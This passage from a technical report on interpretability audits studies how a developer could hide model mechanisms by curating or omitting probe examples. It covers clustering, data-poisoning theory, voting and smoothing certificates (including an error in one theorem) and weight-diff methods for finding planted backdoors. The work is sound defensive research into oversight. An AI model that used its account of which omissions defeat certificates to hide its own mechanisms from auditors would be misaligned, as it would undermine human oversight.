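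DCD-Cluster was very good at separating different tasks. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues ran it on a mix of indirect object identification and sequence completion examples. Without access to the task labels, it sorted the examples into seven groups, each containing only one task. The circuits from each group worked well on their own task and mostly failed on the other. When the researchers split the same examples at random, every circuit worked on both tasks, so the circuits did not reveal that the tasks were different. DCD-Cluster also produced single-task groups in two larger models, with up to four tasks.

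The method had more difficulty with differences within a task. In seven pairs of wordings, each wording's circuit had failed on the other's examples. The method again sorted these examples well, placing at least 87% in groups dominated by one wording. But the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random splits. For the other pairs of wordings, the groups were not consistently more informative than random splits. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the right number of groups for these tests, because the statistical rule typically made about ten groups when there were only two or three wordings.

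An auditor could pool the supplied examples with the trusted sample, group them all, and check how much of each group came from each source. With 600 supplied and 200 trusted examples, about a quarter of each group should come from the trusted sample. If 19 of the 20 examples in a group are trusted, the developer supplied too few examples of whatever the group represents. The auditor can read the group's examples, ask the developer for more like them, or write some.

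Grouping also helps with dilution. Suppose a connection scores 0.5 on 12 of 600 examples and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.01, so the earlier cut-off of 0.02 keeps it out of the circuit. If those 12 examples form their own group, its average there is 0.5, well above the cut-off. Whether they would form one is unknown, since they make up only 2% of the total and the rarest kind of example in Rai and colleagues' mixtures made up about 8%.

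Grouping can't reveal inputs that are in neither set. A small group is a sign of thin coverage, but a kind of input that is missing altogether forms no group. A mechanism that is idle on every example scores zero on all of them, so it doesn't affect the groups either.

### The contamination fraction

A separate body of theory covers what can be learned reliably from data that an opponent partly controls. Most of it concerns data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data.

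Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) set up the general problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. Of $n$ examples, a share $\alpha$ are honest, meaning drawn at random from the population of interest. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, is called the contamination fraction. The theory assumes nothing about the examples in this remainder, so an opponent may have written them after seeing all the honest ones.

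If most of the examples are honest, some simple methods are safe, such as taking the median score. Suppose one connection has 1,001 scores, of which 600 come from honest examples and lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The median is the 501st score in order of size. At most 401 scores can be below 0.4 and at most 401 can be above 0.6, so the median must lie between the two. Taking the average is not safe, because one extreme score can move it by any amount.

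If half the examples are false, no method can reliably estimate the average score of the honest ones. Suppose 500 scores cluster around 0 and 500 cluster around 0.5, with the same spread. Either cluster could be the honest one, and there is no way to tell which from the data. An estimate of 0.25 is off by 0.25 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them. A dishonest developer can make the error as large as they like by moving the false cluster further away.

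Replacing every average with a median in response would be a mistake, because a connection that matters on 4% of inputs has a median score of zero. Methods that resist contamination discount small, unusual groups of examples, and those are the groups an auditor needs to find when looking for a rare mechanism.

### Voting across groups

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a simple way to guarantee that a limited number of edits to a dataset cannot change a result. The method splits the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Each example belongs to only one group, so adding or deleting one can change at most one vote.

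The split has to follow a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of groups, and used the remainder as the group number. If the rule depended on an example's place in the list, deleting the first example would shift all the others and could change every vote.

The method works with any repeatable procedure that turns a dataset into an answer, so an auditor can adapt it to circuits. The auditor splits the probe dataset into 50 groups, keeping each clean input together with its altered version, and runs circuit discovery on each group. Each group's result counts as one vote on whether a given component belongs in the circuit.

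Suppose the vote is 42 to 8 for inclusion. Each edit can at worst turn one vote for into one vote against, which narrows the lead by two. After 16 insertions or deletions, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the component stays in. A 17th could produce a tie at 25. If ties count against inclusion, the general formula for the certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{v_{\text{for}}-v_{\text{against}}-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

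where the brackets mean rounding down. Replacing one example with another is a deletion plus an insertion, and the two may fall in different groups, so a substitution can change two votes. The 42-to-8 majority therefore survives 8 substitutions.

| Vote for including the component | Insertions or deletions it survives | Substitutions it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 42 to 8 | 16 | 8 |
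| 30 to 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 26 to 24 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee is stronger if the only worry is mislabelling. Levine and Feizi have a second version that groups examples by content, ignoring their labels. A wrong label then affects one group instead of two, so the 42-to-8 majority would hold even with 16 mislabelled examples.

The radius can never exceed half the number of groups, so using more groups allows a larger radius but leaves fewer examples in each group. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi got a median radius of 448 edits with 1,200 groups and 509 with 3,000, while accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, going from 50 groups to 250 reduced the median radius from 9 edits to 5 and accuracy from 70% to 56%. With 250 groups, each model was trained on only 200 photographs, and the models were so inaccurate that their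 votes were spread across different labels.

Circuit discovery could have the same problem. If 600 examples are split evenly into 50 groups, each group has 12. Méloux and colleagues often found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was equal to its mean. For such a connection, an average over 12 examples has a standard error of 29% of the mean, compared with 4% over all 600. An auditor who wants 100 examples in each of 50 groups needs 5,000. Grouping adds little computation because attribution methods score each example separately, so the auditor can score them all once and average within each group.

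*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) discusses a conjecture that, if true, puts voting within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each group uses the most data-efficient learning method available. If something similar holds for circuits, the best way to get stronger certificates is to find discovery methods that need fewer examples.

The vote count can also help with rare mechanisms. The connection described earlier is active on only 12 of 600 examples, and those 12 would fall into about 11 of the 50 groups. In a group of 12 examples where it is active on one, the connection averages 0.04, which is above the cut-off of 0.02, so about 11 groups vote for it and 39 against. The majority still leaves it out, but 11 votes are easier to notice than an average of 0.01. Small groups will also produce some votes by chance, so the auditor should check whether the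 groups that voted for the connection share a kind of input.

### Recent certification results

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models. In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 groups of 100 and trained a small model on each group. In the median test case, an opponent would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the combined models choose a different tool. This is close to the maximum possible with 500 groups, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before training. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

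The guarantees were weaker for models trained on human preferences, where the experiments used only 20 groups. Standard voting could certify the first word or word fragment of an answer against nine edits for 10% to 46% of test prompts, depending on the model. A refined voting rule raised that range to 42% to 62%.

Voting also helped against attacks larger than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker used a known attack to alter 10% of the preference data, and it succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but at most 6% of the time against the vote. A wide majority could therefore give an auditor some reassurance even when the number of suspicious examples exceeds the certified radius, though the result comes from one type of attack.

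They also distinguish stability, which means that no small set of edits can change the output at all, from validity, which means that none can produce a particular harmful output. The distinction would suit an audit because it may not matter much if an edit removes a minor connection from the circuit, as long as no small edit can remove a component that the developer's safety argument depends on.

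Other researchers certify ordinary training, without groups or a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the range of values that a model's weights could reach under any allowed tampering. This method is sound, meaning that it never gives a false guarantee, but it is not complete, because the range may be too wide to certify some results that are safe. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) presented the first method that is both sound and complete. They wrote the tampering, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem and solved it for the worst case. So far this works only for small linear models with a fixed order of examples and fixed starting weights. Exact certification is inherently difficult. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves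 that even for linear models, finding the exact number of changes needed to alter one prediction is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

Circuit discovery is easier to check than training in one respect, because the model stays fixed. A changed example alters only one term in an average, whereas in training it alters every later step. For a single connection and a fixed cut-off, the auditor can find the worst effect of deletions by removing the highest-scoring examples first. Suppose a connection scores 0.5 on 60 of 600 examples and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.05. After any 37 deletions, the average is still at least 0.0204, but a 38th can take it below a cut-off of 0.02. Insertions are harder to bound, because a new example might have a large negative score. Circuits that keep a fixed number of top-ranked connections are also harder to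 bound, because an edit changes the other connections' scores too.

### Several candidate answers and a small trusted sample

When half or more of the data may be hostile, Charikar and colleagues ask for a short list of answers instead of a single one. They call a problem list-decodable if an efficient method can produce at most $m$ answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate within a chosen error. In the example with two clusters of scores, the list would be 0 and 0.5.

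This can work even when honest examples are a small minority, because hostile examples that resemble the honest ones can move the answer only a little, and very different ones form a separate cluster that becomes another entry on the list. Accuracy does fall as the honest share, $\alpha$, shrinks. For estimates of an average, the error grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so it about doubles when the honest share falls from 40% to 10%.

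An auditor can then use a small trusted sample to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. It combines a large untrusted dataset, of which a fraction $\alpha$ is honest, with $k$ checked examples. They expect the required $k$ to grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

Suppose an auditor has four candidate circuits, one of which is right. The right one reproduces the model's answer on every trusted example, while each wrong one does so only half the time. The chance that a particular wrong circuit passes $k$ examples is $1/2^k$, so the chance that at least one of the three passes is at most $3/2^k$. Six trusted examples bring this below 5%. With 100 candidates instead of four, the auditor needs only 11 examples.

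Later work has extended the idea and found limits. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a program can still learn a simple threshold rule from online workers when most of them are hostile. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that older methods produced only lists of rough estimates, and that even with a trusted sample, you cannot pick an accurate answer from a list that doesn't contain one. It studies when more accurate lists are possible. How best to combine a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data is still an open question, even in theory.

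For an audit, DCD-Cluster could supply the list, with one circuit per group, but without Charikar and colleagues' guarantee. The auditor should be slow to discard candidates. In learning theory, the rejected answers are wrong, but a model can have several real circuits at once, each for different inputs. A circuit that fails on 11 ordinary trusted examples may be a rare mechanism that none of them triggered. The trusted sample can show which circuit explains ordinary use, but the auditor still needs to explain the others.

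### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume a limit on the hostile examples, either as a number of edits or as a share of the data. An interpretability audit may not have such a limit, because the developer may have chosen every example, which could leave no honest ones. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about the untrusted data, using it cannot reduce the amount of trusted data needed.

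Ghitu and Wicker stress that voting certificates do not require a clean dataset. But the certificates cover only datasets close to the one the auditor was given. With a vote of 42 to 8, any dataset within 8 substitutions of the supplied one gives the same result, which is 1.3% of the examples if the supplied set has 600. The auditor cannot calculate from the supplied examples whether a set collected by an impartial person would be that close, because that depends on how the developer chose the examples.

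The strongest certificates can be the least useful. A component that is idle on all 600 examples gets no votes in any group. Since ties also count against inclusion, its exclusion survives 25 edits, the most that 50 groups allow. The auditor would get the same certificate if the developer had left out several hundred examples that activate the component.

The theory was also developed for training data, where a hostile example typically teaches the model something false. In an interpretability audit, the model is already trained and its responses to curated examples are genuine, so the harm comes from the examples left out. Charikar and colleagues allow for hostile additions but assume the honest examples are a random draw from the population. A developer who removes inconvenient examples breaks that assumption without adding any false ones, and every remaining example would pass inspection.

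The limit is realistic in some audits. If 50 outside contractors each collected some of the examples and delivered them straight to the auditor, the auditor could treat each contractor's examples as one group with one vote. A dishonest contractor could change only that vote, however many examples they altered, and 16 dishonest contractors could not overturn a 42-to-8 majority. This protection would fail if the developer filtered the deliveries first or told all the contractors what to leave out.

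When the developer chose all the supplied examples, the auditor can still limit the damage by running circuit discovery separately on the trusted sample and the supplied examples, then investigating every mechanism that appears in either. Pooling the two would be a mistake, because 600 supplied examples could dilute a mechanism that shows up clearly in 200 trusted ones. With separate runs, the supplied examples can add findings without removing any that the trusted sample would have revealed. This takes more work, since the auditor has to investigate more mechanisms, many of them harmless.

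## Certifying a circuit against edits to the dataset

The voting methods covered so far protect models against tampering with their training data. Anani and colleagues built one for circuit discovery, called Certified Circuits. It reruns discovery on many random subsets of a probe dataset and keeps the components that nearly every run selects. It then calculates how many examples someone could insert, delete or replace without changing the result. This could help an auditor show that a finding does not depend on a few examples. However, the proof supports a weaker guarantee than the one the researchers state, and neither guarantee covers a dataset that a developer curated from the start.

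### Voting over random deletions

Certified Circuits is a form of randomized smoothing, a technique developed to protect image classifiers. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image very slightly. To prevent this, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and uses the classifier's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the defender can prove that no small change to the original image would alter it.

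Noise of this kind doesn't suit a list of separate items, such as the bytes in a file or the prompts in a dataset. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) instead deleted items at random and tested this on malware detection. Their detector classified 96.5% of files correctly even though each run deleted 99.5% of a file's bytes, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, so for half the files no edit to 137 bytes or fewer could change the classification.

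Anani and colleagues treat the probe dataset as the file and each example as a byte. The procedure works like this:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Run circuit discovery on the examples that remain, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh deletions. The experiments used 1,000 runs.
4. Calculate the share of runs that selected each component.
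5. Compare that share with a threshold $t$, such as 0.95. If more than $t$ of the runs selected the component, rule it in. If more than $t$ of them left it out, rule it out. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the components ruled in. Fischer, Baader and Vechev used the same three-way rule in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) to certify programs that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or car. Without the option to abstain, a single unstable pixel could prevent certification of the whole image.

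A component could also pass the threshold by luck, because 1,000 runs are only a sample of all the possible deletions. Anani and colleagues apply a statistical test to each count and make it stricter the more components they test. In their main image model, which has 3,840 components, a component needs at least 982 of the 1,000 votes to pass a threshold of 0.95. The chance that any of the 3,840 decisions is wrong is then at most 0.1%.

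Ordinary discovery for one type of image took about a second on a single graphics card, and repeating it 1,000 times took 17 minutes. But the model's response to an image is the same in every run, so the researchers computed each image's scores once and reused them. This cut the time for all 1,000 runs to 2.4 seconds.

### How many edits the certificate covers

The certified radius follows from a short argument. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the runs select a component, and someone then replaces $r$ examples in the dataset. Some runs delete all $r$ of those examples anyway. Each deletion has probability $p$, so this happens in a share $p^r$ of runs. In those runs, the old dataset and the new one leave exactly the same examples, so discovery selects the same components. In the worst case, every other run that had selected the component now leaves it out. The new share $\mu'$ therefore satisfies

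$$\mu' \ge \mu - (1-p^r)$$

The component keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is at least one half. Every component that the procedure rules in has $\mu$ above $t$, so it is enough that $p^r \ge 1.5 - t$. Taking logarithms gives the certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The same argument applies to components ruled out of the circuit, with the votes reversed. Huang and colleagues proved that replacing examples is the worst case, so the radius also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

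With $t$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.6, the formula gives 0.598 / 0.511, or 1.17, which rounds down to one edit. One replacement can reduce a 95% vote to 55%, and a second can reduce it to 31%. With $p$ = 0.99, the formula gives 59.5, so the certificate covers 59 edits. After 59 replacements the vote is still at least 50.3%, but after 60 it could be 49.7%.

A stricter threshold helps only a little. As $t$ approaches 1, the radius approaches $\log(0.5)/\log p$, which is 1.36 for $p$ = 0.6 and just under 69 for $p$ = 0.99. Even if every run agrees, the certificate can't cover more edits than that. To get a much larger radius, the auditor has to delete more of the data:

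| Deletion probability | Radius at a threshold of 0.95 | Largest possible radius | Examples left per run, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 68 | 1 |

### Results on images and text

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small. For ResNet-101, they found a separate circuit for each of 100 types of object, using 50 ImageNet photographs per type. They switched off everything outside each circuit and checked how often the remaining network still named the object correctly. For GPT-2 small, they found circuits with EAP-IG, using 100 prompts per task. The tasks included indirect object identification and continuing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" with the following year.

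These results use whichever circuit size gave the highest accuracy. Size is the share of the model's components or connections that the circuit keeps.

| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% at size 70% | 95% at size 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs picked to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% at size 40% | 94% at size 34% |
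| Indirect objects | 100% | 100% at size 30% | 100% at size 13% |
| Indirect objects, harder prompts with added distractions | 79% | 85% at size 30% | 91% at size 30% |
| Next year | 100% | 100% at size 4% | 100% at size 1% |

The certified circuit's high accuracy on ImageNet-A is a worrying sign that it does not explain the full model. The full model gets 93% of those photographs wrong, so a circuit that described it faithfully would get most of them wrong too. The certified circuit gets 94% right, which means it is doing something the model does not do. The test also overrates circuits that lean towards one answer, because it runs each circuit only on photographs of its own type of object. A circuit for digital watches that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet, the researchers also used the same photographs to find and test the circuits.

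The language results are easier to interpret, but the ordinary circuits already scored at or near 100% on most language tests, so the main gain is in size. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because the researchers tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability for each task and reported the best one. On a third model, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits reached almost the same peak accuracy.

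The method makes circuits more repeatable. When Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times on the same photographs, with different random deletions each time, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. An auditor could therefore rerun a developer's certification and expect nearly the same circuit. The strict threshold also produced more accurate circuits than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs.

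### How a certified component can leave the circuit

Anani and colleagues claim to prove that a limited number of edits to the dataset cannot change the certified circuit. Their theorem states that every component the procedure includes or excludes keeps that status on any dataset within the radius. But the proof in the appendix shows only that the majority stays on the same side, and a component needs far more than a majority to remain in the circuit.

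Suppose every run selects a component, and the auditor uses the researchers' main settings for images, $t$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.6. The component scores 0.05 on each of 100 examples, and its average must reach 0.02 for inclusion. Someone then replaces one example with one on which the component scores −2. A typical run keeps about 40 examples. If the new example is among them, the component's average falls below zero and the run leaves the component out. Runs keep the new example 40% of the time, so the component's vote falls from 100% to 60%.

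That is still a majority, as the proof guarantees, but it is far below 95%, so the procedure now abstains and the component drops out of the certified circuit. A single edit has changed the circuit even though the certified radius is 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

The circuit can also gain components. If 94% of runs select a component, the procedure abstains on it. Deleting one example that counts against the component might raise the vote to 96%, which would add it to the circuit. Even if the theorem were true, it wouldn't apply to components the procedure initially abstains on, so the circuit as a whole could still change.

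The mistake is older than Certified Circuits. Fischer and colleagues stated their theorem for pixels in the same way and supported it with a result about majorities. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats their version. The mistake does less harm in images, because a pixel that changes to an abstention leaves a visible blank. When a component changes to an abstention, it is left out of the circuit, and someone who reads only the list of components can't tell that this happened.

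The correct guarantee is still useful. Within the certified radius, no component can go from certified in to certified out, or the other way round. If the auditor also wants a component to stay in the circuit, its vote must remain above $t$ after the edits. Huang and colleagues' more general formula covers this, and gives

$$r_{\text{stay}} = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1+t-\mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

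This radius is much smaller. The table shows it for the settings in Anani and colleagues' main results, in the best case, where every possible run would select the component:

| Deletion probability | Threshold | Published radius | Edits after which the component surely stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 42 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 | 10 |
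| 0.99 | 0.95 | 59 | 5 |

Raising the threshold makes the published radius larger, but a component's vote then has less far to fall before the component leaves the circuit. In practice the last column is slightly optimistic, because 1,000 unanimous runs prove only that the true vote is above about 98.5%. Using that bound lowers the figure in the last row from 5 edits to 3.

### What abstentions can reveal

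Anani and colleagues regard abstention mainly as a way to remove clutter. In the circuit for digital watches, the procedure kept components that responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the components it abstained on responded to hands and wrists, which appear in only some pictures of watches. Dropping them made the circuit smaller and more accurate.

An auditor should be more suspicious of components whose selection depends on which examples are in the dataset, because a rare mechanism would show the same dependence. Suppose a connection scores 0.5 on inputs that trigger a dangerous mechanism and zero on all others, and the cut-off is again 0.02. If 20 of the dataset's 1,000 examples are triggers, the connection's average score is 0.01, so ordinary discovery leaves it out.

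With $p$ = 0.99, each run keeps about ten examples. If one of them is a trigger, the connection averages about 0.05 in that run, and discovery selects it. The chance that a run contains at least one of the 20 triggers is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. So 82% of runs leave the connection out, which is short of the 95% needed to rule it out, and the procedure abstains. The same reasoning gives the outcome for other numbers of triggers, assuming enough runs to measure the votes exactly:

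| Triggers among 1,000 examples | Ordinary circuit discovery | Certified Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Leaves the connection out | Rules it out |
| 6 to 39 | Leaves it out | Abstains |
| 40 to 298 | Includes it | Abstains |
| 299 or more | Includes it | Rules it in |

An auditor who reads only the certified circuit is more likely to miss the connection than one who uses ordinary discovery, because triggers must make up about 30% of the dataset for the connection to enter the certified circuit, compared with 4% for ordinary discovery. But six triggers are enough to cause an abstention on the connection, so an auditor who also reads the abstentions is better off than with ordinary discovery. With only 1,000 runs, three triggers would usually be enough, because the statistical test is less able to rule out connections when there are fewer runs.

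Examining the components that the procedure abstains on may be a lot of work. With 50 photographs per type of object, Anani and colleagues' procedure abstained on up to 50–75% of components as they raised the radius, which is 1,900 to 2,900 components in ResNet-101. With 500 photographs per type, it abstained on fewer than 30% at every radius up to 11, which could still mean about 1,100 components.

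The auditor can shorten the list by recording which inputs each run contained. Every run that selected the connection in the example would contain at least one of the same 20 inputs. A component that is merely noisy would not show this pattern. The researchers' faster implementation already stores a score for every input, so the auditor could also sort the abstained components by their highest score on any one input and start with those that respond very strongly to a few inputs.

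### Runs with no examples left

Another problem is that the largest radii in the language experiments depend on runs that often delete every prompt. Anani and colleagues had 100 prompts per task, and to reach radii of 42, 50 and 59 they deleted each one with probability 0.99. The chance that a run deletes all 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and another 37% of runs keep exactly one. Circuit discovery has nothing to average when no prompts are left, and the paper's pseudocode has no rule for this case.

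If an empty run counts as selecting nothing, no component can get more than 63% of the votes. The lowest threshold in the experiments is 85%, so the certified circuit would be empty. The researchers report working circuits at these settings, so they must have used a different rule for empty runs.

An empty run might return a fixed default circuit. Huang and colleagues' proof allows this, because it treats an empty list as a valid input. But any component missing from the default circuit is again limited to 63% of the votes, so the procedure could never rule it in, and the certified circuit could contain only components that discovery selects without seeing any data. Likewise, the procedure could never rule out a component in the default circuit, because it automatically gets 37% of the votes.

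The remaining possibility is to skip empty runs or draw them again. This is the most sensible rule for finding a good circuit, but it breaks the formula for the radius, which assumes that the procedure deletes every example independently and counts every result. When a dataset has $n$ examples and the procedure uses only non-empty runs, the share of runs that avoid all $r$ replaced examples is no longer $p^r$ but

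$$\frac{p^r-p^n}{1-p^n}$$

Using this in the earlier argument reduces the replacement radius from 59 to 33 at a threshold of 0.95, from 50 to 29 at 0.90, and from 42 to 24 at 0.85.

The original figure of 59 was implausible anyway. If someone replaces 59 of 100 prompts, 71% of the non-empty runs contain at least one new prompt. The formula still guarantees a majority because 55% of all runs contain no new prompt, but two thirds of those runs are empty. Anani and colleagues write that the certificate for 59 edits comes "essentially for free" on the task about years, but it seems to come largely from the empty runs. Anyone who relies on a large radius should check how the published code treats empty runs.

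The radii of 8 and 9 for indirect objects don't have this problem, because they were computed with a deletion probability of 0.95, at which only 0.6% of runs are empty.

The real solution is to use more examples. With 1,000 examples and $p$ = 0.99, only about one run in 23,000 keeps no examples, and the average run keeps ten. When Anani and colleagues tried this with photographs, the certified circuits beat ordinary ones on all five image collections. With 50 photographs, the same $p$ made the circuits clearly worse, because most runs had no photographs left.

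Ten examples may still be too few to score a connection accurately. To keep about 100 in each run with a deletion probability of 0.99, the auditor needs 10,000 examples. With 5,000, the auditor could use a probability of 0.98 and get a radius of 29. Splitting the same examples into 50 fixed groups of 100, as in the earlier voting method, covers at most 12 replacements, though that guarantee has no chance of statistical error.

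### When the supplied dataset is the problem

Like the earlier voting certificates, this one covers only datasets close to the auditor's. It can show that a few mistakes in an honest dataset, or later changes to it, would not reverse a ruling. But if the developer curated the dataset from the start, an honest one may be hundreds of edits away, too far for the certificate to cover.

Anani and colleagues have in mind a practitioner who adds examples, removes outliers or swaps in equivalent images and expects the circuit to stay the same. They mention auditing as a use for circuits but do not claim that their method protects an auditor from a hostile developer.

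Huang and colleagues designed their certificates to withstand an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector and unlimited computing power. But someone who disguises malicious software has to keep the program working, and known attacks make many small edits one after another, so each edit adds difficulty. A developer who assembles a probe dataset doesn't have this constraint and can choose 1,000 different examples as easily as one.

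The certificate is useful against a developer when something else limits how many edits the developer can make. Suppose an outside firm collects 1,000 numbered records, and the rules let the developer withhold up to 20 as confidential. The auditor can check that limit by counting the missing numbers. If 20 are missing, the certificate for the remaining 980 records covers 59 edits at $p$ = 0.99 and $t$ = 0.95. Restoring the missing records takes 20 edits, so the complete set is within the radius. If the procedure excluded a component on the 980 records, most runs on all 1,000 would exclude it too.

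That is less reassuring than it sounds. If all 20 withheld records were triggers for a dangerous mechanism, most runs on the complete set would still leave the mechanism out, as in the earlier example. But the procedure would abstain on the complete set, whereas on the 980 records it rules the component out. A certificate that holds despite 59 bad examples would also hold if 59 important ones were missing, so a larger radius should not reassure an auditor who hopes a component is absent. The auditor would do better to read the 20 records at the developer's office and run them through the model there.

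Certificates are more useful for components that the developer relies on. Suppose the developer argues that a model is safe because certain components make it refuse harmful requests. The argument requires those components to be in the circuit for refusals, and the auditor wants to know whether they appear there only because of a few chosen examples. Votes just over the threshold would be weak support for including them, while near-unanimous votes on a large dataset would be much stronger. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of harmful request in the dataset.

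### Certifying a circuit against changes to its inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different kind of guarantee. Anani and colleagues ask whether discovery would return the same circuit from a slightly different dataset. Hadad and colleagues take a particular circuit and prove that it behaves like the full model on every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. For an image $x$, the region contains every image $z$ that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The circuit $C$ passes if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's output throughout the region:

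$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\epsilon$$

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. Ordinary faithfulness tests try only a sample of inputs, and in their experiments, circuits that had passed such tests could stop matching the model after tiny changes to an image.

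Their second guarantee covers the values that researchers feed to the parts of the model outside the circuit. Those values usually come from altered inputs that somebody chose, and the choice can change the faithfulness score. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the circuit matches the model for every set of values that inputs in a chosen region could produce. If the auditor chooses the region, the developer has much less influence over the altered inputs.

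The paper also explains why a small, faithful circuit may not be the only one. In one example, a toy network with six parts always outputs its second input. One part can produce this output alone, and two others can produce it only together. An auditor who found only the pair could prove that it was faithful and had no superfluous parts, but would still have missed the part that produces the output alone.

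The main obstacle is scale. Hadad and colleagues build circuits by trying to remove one component at a time and verifying the rest each time. One pass over a model with 3,840 components takes 3,840 verifications, and repeating the passes until no single component can be removed could take millions. A quicker search needs about a dozen but guarantees much less about the circuit's size. Anani and colleagues point out that the verifiers restrict the method to small models and simple image collections, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, while their own method works with GPT-2 small.

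Small changes to an image also cover only a narrow range of inputs. Suppose a yellow sticker on a stop sign triggers a hidden mechanism in a model that reads traffic signs. The sticker changes some pixels by far more than a small $\epsilon$ allows, so a photograph with the sticker lies outside the region around the same photograph without it. If no photograph in the dataset has such a sticker, a circuit that omits the hidden mechanism can pass verification.

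## Searching for mechanisms the dataset never triggers

Omission is the hardest form of curation to deal with, because a mechanism that no example triggers leaves no trace in anything an auditor can compute from the examples. The auditor has to examine the weights, features learned from other text, another version of the model, the training data, or the model's responses to new prompts. Researchers have used all of these to find behaviours that they or their colleagues had planted. Each approach still depends on the developer for something, and so far each has missed too much to rule out a mechanism.

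### Reading the weights

The weights contain a hidden mechanism whether or not anything has triggered it, and although a large model's weights are unreadable as a whole, a change in them can sometimes be read. Most of this work concerns finetuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. An auditor who has the model from before and after can subtract one set of weights from the other, then split the difference for each weight matrix into simple parts:

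$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each part, when the activity entering the matrix matches the pattern $v_i$, the finetuned model adds the direction $u_i$ to its internal state, with strength $\sigma_i$. Without needing an input that triggers the mechanism, the auditor keeps the few strongest parts and works out which words each $u_i$ would make the model more likely to write.

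Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on an open model with 4 billion weights. They had planted five backdoors in it, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. One made the model bring up whales, so a good method should put "whale" near the top of its word lists. Their best method, which also estimates how later layers transform each direction, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it among many lists of mostly irrelevant words.

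They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A variant of the method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in a control model with no backdoor as in a backdoored model. A high rank therefore shows that finetuning taught the model to detect a phrase, but doesn't show that the phrase activates anything. Each method they compared failed against at least one attempt at evasion, but weight comparisons and activation comparisons had different weaknesses, so using both helps an auditor.

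In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise each finetuned model's weight change on one page, then gave GPT-6 Astra the page and a note on what the finetuning was supposed to do. The finetuned models were tiny, with 270 million weights, and the backdoor made them write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows of the page that showed the backdoor, and 41 when he removed the same number of other rows.

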